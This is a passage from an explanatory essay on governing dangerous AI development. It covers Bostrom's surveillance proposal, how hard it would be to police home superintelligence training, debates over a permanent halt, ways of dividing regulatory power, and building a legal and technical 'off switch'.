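In 2019 Bostrom set out the best-known argument for going much further. He compared inventions to balls drawn from an urn, one of which might be a "black ball" that destroys the civilization that draws it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, for example, a few people would, and ordinary policing would catch them too late.

Bostrom concluded that surviving such an invention might require very strong global governance and enough surveillance to stop almost anyone from doing forbidden work. In one version, everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, and software would look for signs of that work. He was exploring what safety might require, and he acknowledged that the system could enable tyranny.

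A home computer that could train superintelligence would be this kind of invention. If ten people tried each year for 30 years, police would have to stop about 99.997 percent of attempts to keep the chance of any of them succeeding below 1 percent. No policing that respects the privacy of homes and computers stops anywhere near that share.

Surveillance might still fail, because the officials who run it could build superintelligence themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that holding technology at its present level forever would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities", and they oppose a permanent halt even if it would not require such control.

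Carlsmith is most worried about who would hold power. Within one country, a regulator can approve an AI system without owning it, much as aviation officials certify planes they did not build. Rival countries may lack a neutral regulator, and inspectors who saw a company's methods might pass them to their own governments. The simplest solution is a single international project or one dominant country, but either could become dangerously powerful.

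He suggests dividing authority among several independent bodies, requiring them to be open about their work, and giving their powers an expiry date. An expiry date limits abuse but also gives opponents of the ban regular chances to end it.

Some critics think these powers are premature while the danger is still uncertain. Alexander replies that governments probably won't adopt strong controls until the danger is much clearer, so for now they should take cheap, reversible steps that would let them act quickly. Barnett and Scher similarly want governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt AI development, before deciding whether to use it.

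Waiting for clearer evidence has a price, because that evidence may be AI systems that can already do most of the research.
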